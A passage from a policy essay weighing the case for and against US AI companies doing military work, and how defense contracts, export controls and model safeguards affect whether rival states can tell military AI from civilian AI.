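Governments rarely calculate how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963, during negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgments. A nervous government will accept less uncertainty, regardless of what American companies publish.

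The United States is the one real case of a country widening its response because it could no longer tell a rival's civilian companies from its military ones. Its Entity List restricts American technology exports to named foreign organizations. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese entries listed for military use rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025, as Xi Jinping's government pressed civilian companies to support the armed forces. In October 2022 the United States went further, taking what Kot calls a "better safe than sorry" approach, and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China, including ordinary commercial products, whoever the buyer was.

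Washington's response to China is the best evidence that a blurred line between military and civilian industry can lead to sweeping measures, but it supports only part of the argument about American companies. China had declared the fusion of the two a national strategy, a much stronger statement than a set of contracts. Even then, Washington restricted certain advanced technologies and did not cut off trade with every Chinese company. It also had to correct mistakes, as when the Pentagon took the phone maker Xiaomi off a list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi fought the label. Relations were getting worse throughout, so hostility may explain some of the change.

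Kot did not study how China sees the United States, but cites research suggesting that Chinese strategists have long regarded America's civilian and defense industries as closely integrated, and have modeled some of their own policy on that integration. If so, the moves since 2024 mostly confirmed what Chinese strategists already believed. Shared technology also doesn't have to bring suspicion on everyone who uses it. The Navy relies on Linux, for example, but this has not made every company that runs Linux look like a military contractor.

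### What a rival can still learn

Some signs of defense and national security use remain, including isolated networks and government-only models such as Claude Gov. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that running military AI on separate networks with its own hardware could produce signs that monitors can detect.

Such signs help a rival identify military AI, but they are much less useful for showing that other AI is civilian. The existence of Claude Gov doesn't prove that the ordinary Claude is civilian, because agencies have used the ordinary version too. Hardware that could certify a particular computing job as civilian is still a proposal.

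A stronger objection is that rivals now know more about which companies do military work, and on what terms, than they did when the bans were in force. In 2023 a foreign analyst had only a few words in OpenAI's usage policy, but by late 2026 the same analyst could read hundreds of pages of Pentagon contracts, two court rulings and an official list of the companies on classified networks.

However, nearly all of this information can only confirm military work, not rule it out. A signed contract, for example, shows that a company works for the Pentagon, but it can't show that a given model or building does not. Much of the information also came out only through lawsuits, and a rival can't count on more of them. Hickey recommended in 2024 that AI developers adopt clear rules for cooperating with the military. Public rules of that kind would be a steadier source of evidence than documents released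 through courts or records requests.

The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard notes that once leading companies lifted their bans, smaller states could license their models for military use instead of building their own. A rival would have to look for those customers as well as Pentagon contracts.

It is uncertain how much any of this changes a rival's mind. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect. When words and actions conflict, he expects the actions to count for more. A suspicious government will therefore give the contracts more weight than any promise that comes with them. If a company brought back its old ban, that government would probably not be reassured for long, because it had seen how easily the company dropped the ban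 before.

### The case for defense work

Supporters of defense work argue first that it helps deter adversaries. The Atlantic Council argues that AI can combine information faster than people can, giving commanders a clearer view of a battle, and that it could strengthen deterrence by making cheap uncrewed systems possible. It could also keep American troops out of danger. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) adds that China and Russia already use their civilian industries for military purposes. On this view, American companies that stay out weaken their own side without restraining anyone else.

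This is a serious argument for building military AI, but not for making it hard to recognize. An army can't deter an enemy with a capability the enemy doesn't know about. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states get more deterrence in peacetime from military technology that others can tell apart from civilian technology. Mueller cautions that if the leading country boasts that AI will transform warfare, it may encourage an already insecure rival to attack before falling further behind. Companies, however, have an incentive to make such claims because they attract investors.

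Supporters also appeal to democratic control. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) asks whether it would be right to use an AI weapon that could destroy dangerous drone swarms almost instantly but had a small chance of also firing on a civilian flight. The Pentagon argues, as in its dispute with Anthropic, that the military, which answers to elected officials, should make such decisions rather than company executives.

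Critics reply that the rush to adopt AI gives technologists more power over such decisions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military has let AI developers decide how much risk is tolerable, when governments and legislatures should decide. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that AI companies subvert democratic processes when they settle questions of risk "with life-or-death consequences."

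The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. In Axios' example, an officer may decide whether to fire the weapon, but engineers have already decided what failure rate is acceptable for shipping it. Voters can't judge either decision if the government redacts the relevant parts of the contract. Democratic control also does not answer the point about rivals. The Chinese foreign ministry complained that the American government directs technology companies toward its own goals, and stronger government control would confirm that complaint.

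The remaining argument is that companies that do national security work can build better safeguards than companies that stay out of it. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe and security, explains why safeguards in the model might matter for surveillance. A linguist at the National Security Agency who understood all 22 Arabic dialects would be so rare that the agency would save that person for important targets. A model that handles every dialect removes that shortage and the practical limit it put on how many people the agency can listen to. Anthropic wanted to build limits into the model to replace the ones that came from scarce staff.

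The Pentagon has meanwhile sharply reduced its efforts to test major weapons and assess the danger to civilians, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. These weaker checks make a careful supplier more valuable, but they also make the Pentagon less likely to preserve that supplier's safeguards, especially under an "any lawful use" contract.

Even good safeguards would not reassure a rival that couldn't examine them. Hickey proposes a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies," named after an agreement that let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another. States would test the capabilities of each other's models, probably starting with allies. Hickey admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm that a weapon used the model they had tested, because software is easy to change. Safeguards could help reassure rivals if governments agreed to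 something like this, but governments have not yet done so.

### The case against it

Some objections to defense work would apply even if the United States had no rivals. Models make mistakes, officers may trust them too much, and military customers may push developers to accept lower safety standards. Other objections concern countries that are not enemies. Chatham House (2026), the British think tank, reports that countries that depend on foreign technology have begun to worry about AI companies' growing entanglement with governments and militaries, and that more of them are looking for suppliers they trust. American companies could therefore lose civilian customers abroad even if no rival acted against them.

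After the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites, SMEX, a digital rights organization that works in the Middle East, called data centers the latest example of the danger of blurring military and civilian technology. Hospitals, schools and payment systems in the region increasingly depend on data centers. Pure DC, a British operator, paused all investment there after one of its sites was damaged. SMEX says data centers should not be lawful targets, but it also wants governments, data center operators and their tenants to keep military and civilian work strictly apart.

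The case against defense work thus gives more weight to the problem of rivals than the case for it does. Refusing military contracts is still a poor solution, because one company's refusal helps mainly that company. In the invented example, the operators of only 15 of the 200 sites hold no defense contract, and a rival would put the chance that any given one of those 15 is military at 33 percent. Its estimate for the other 185 would not improve. If every developer refused, the military could still run open models it had already downloaded, and the government could try to compel the developers of closed models.

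Separating military AI from civilian AI is a better answer, and companies can do it without giving up defense work. It may even require that work, since only a company that supplies the military can give it a distinct version. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies accept restrictive rules when the alternative is losing customers. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. The Pentagon could buy only AI that runs on recognizably military hardware, which would give its suppliers a commercial reason to comply. Vaynman and Volpe caution that such rules would fail if a state could gain a large or lasting advantage by secretly breaking them.

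The Pentagon's purchasing rules currently discourage developers from building distinct military versions of their models. A developer that took several months to build one would miss Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.
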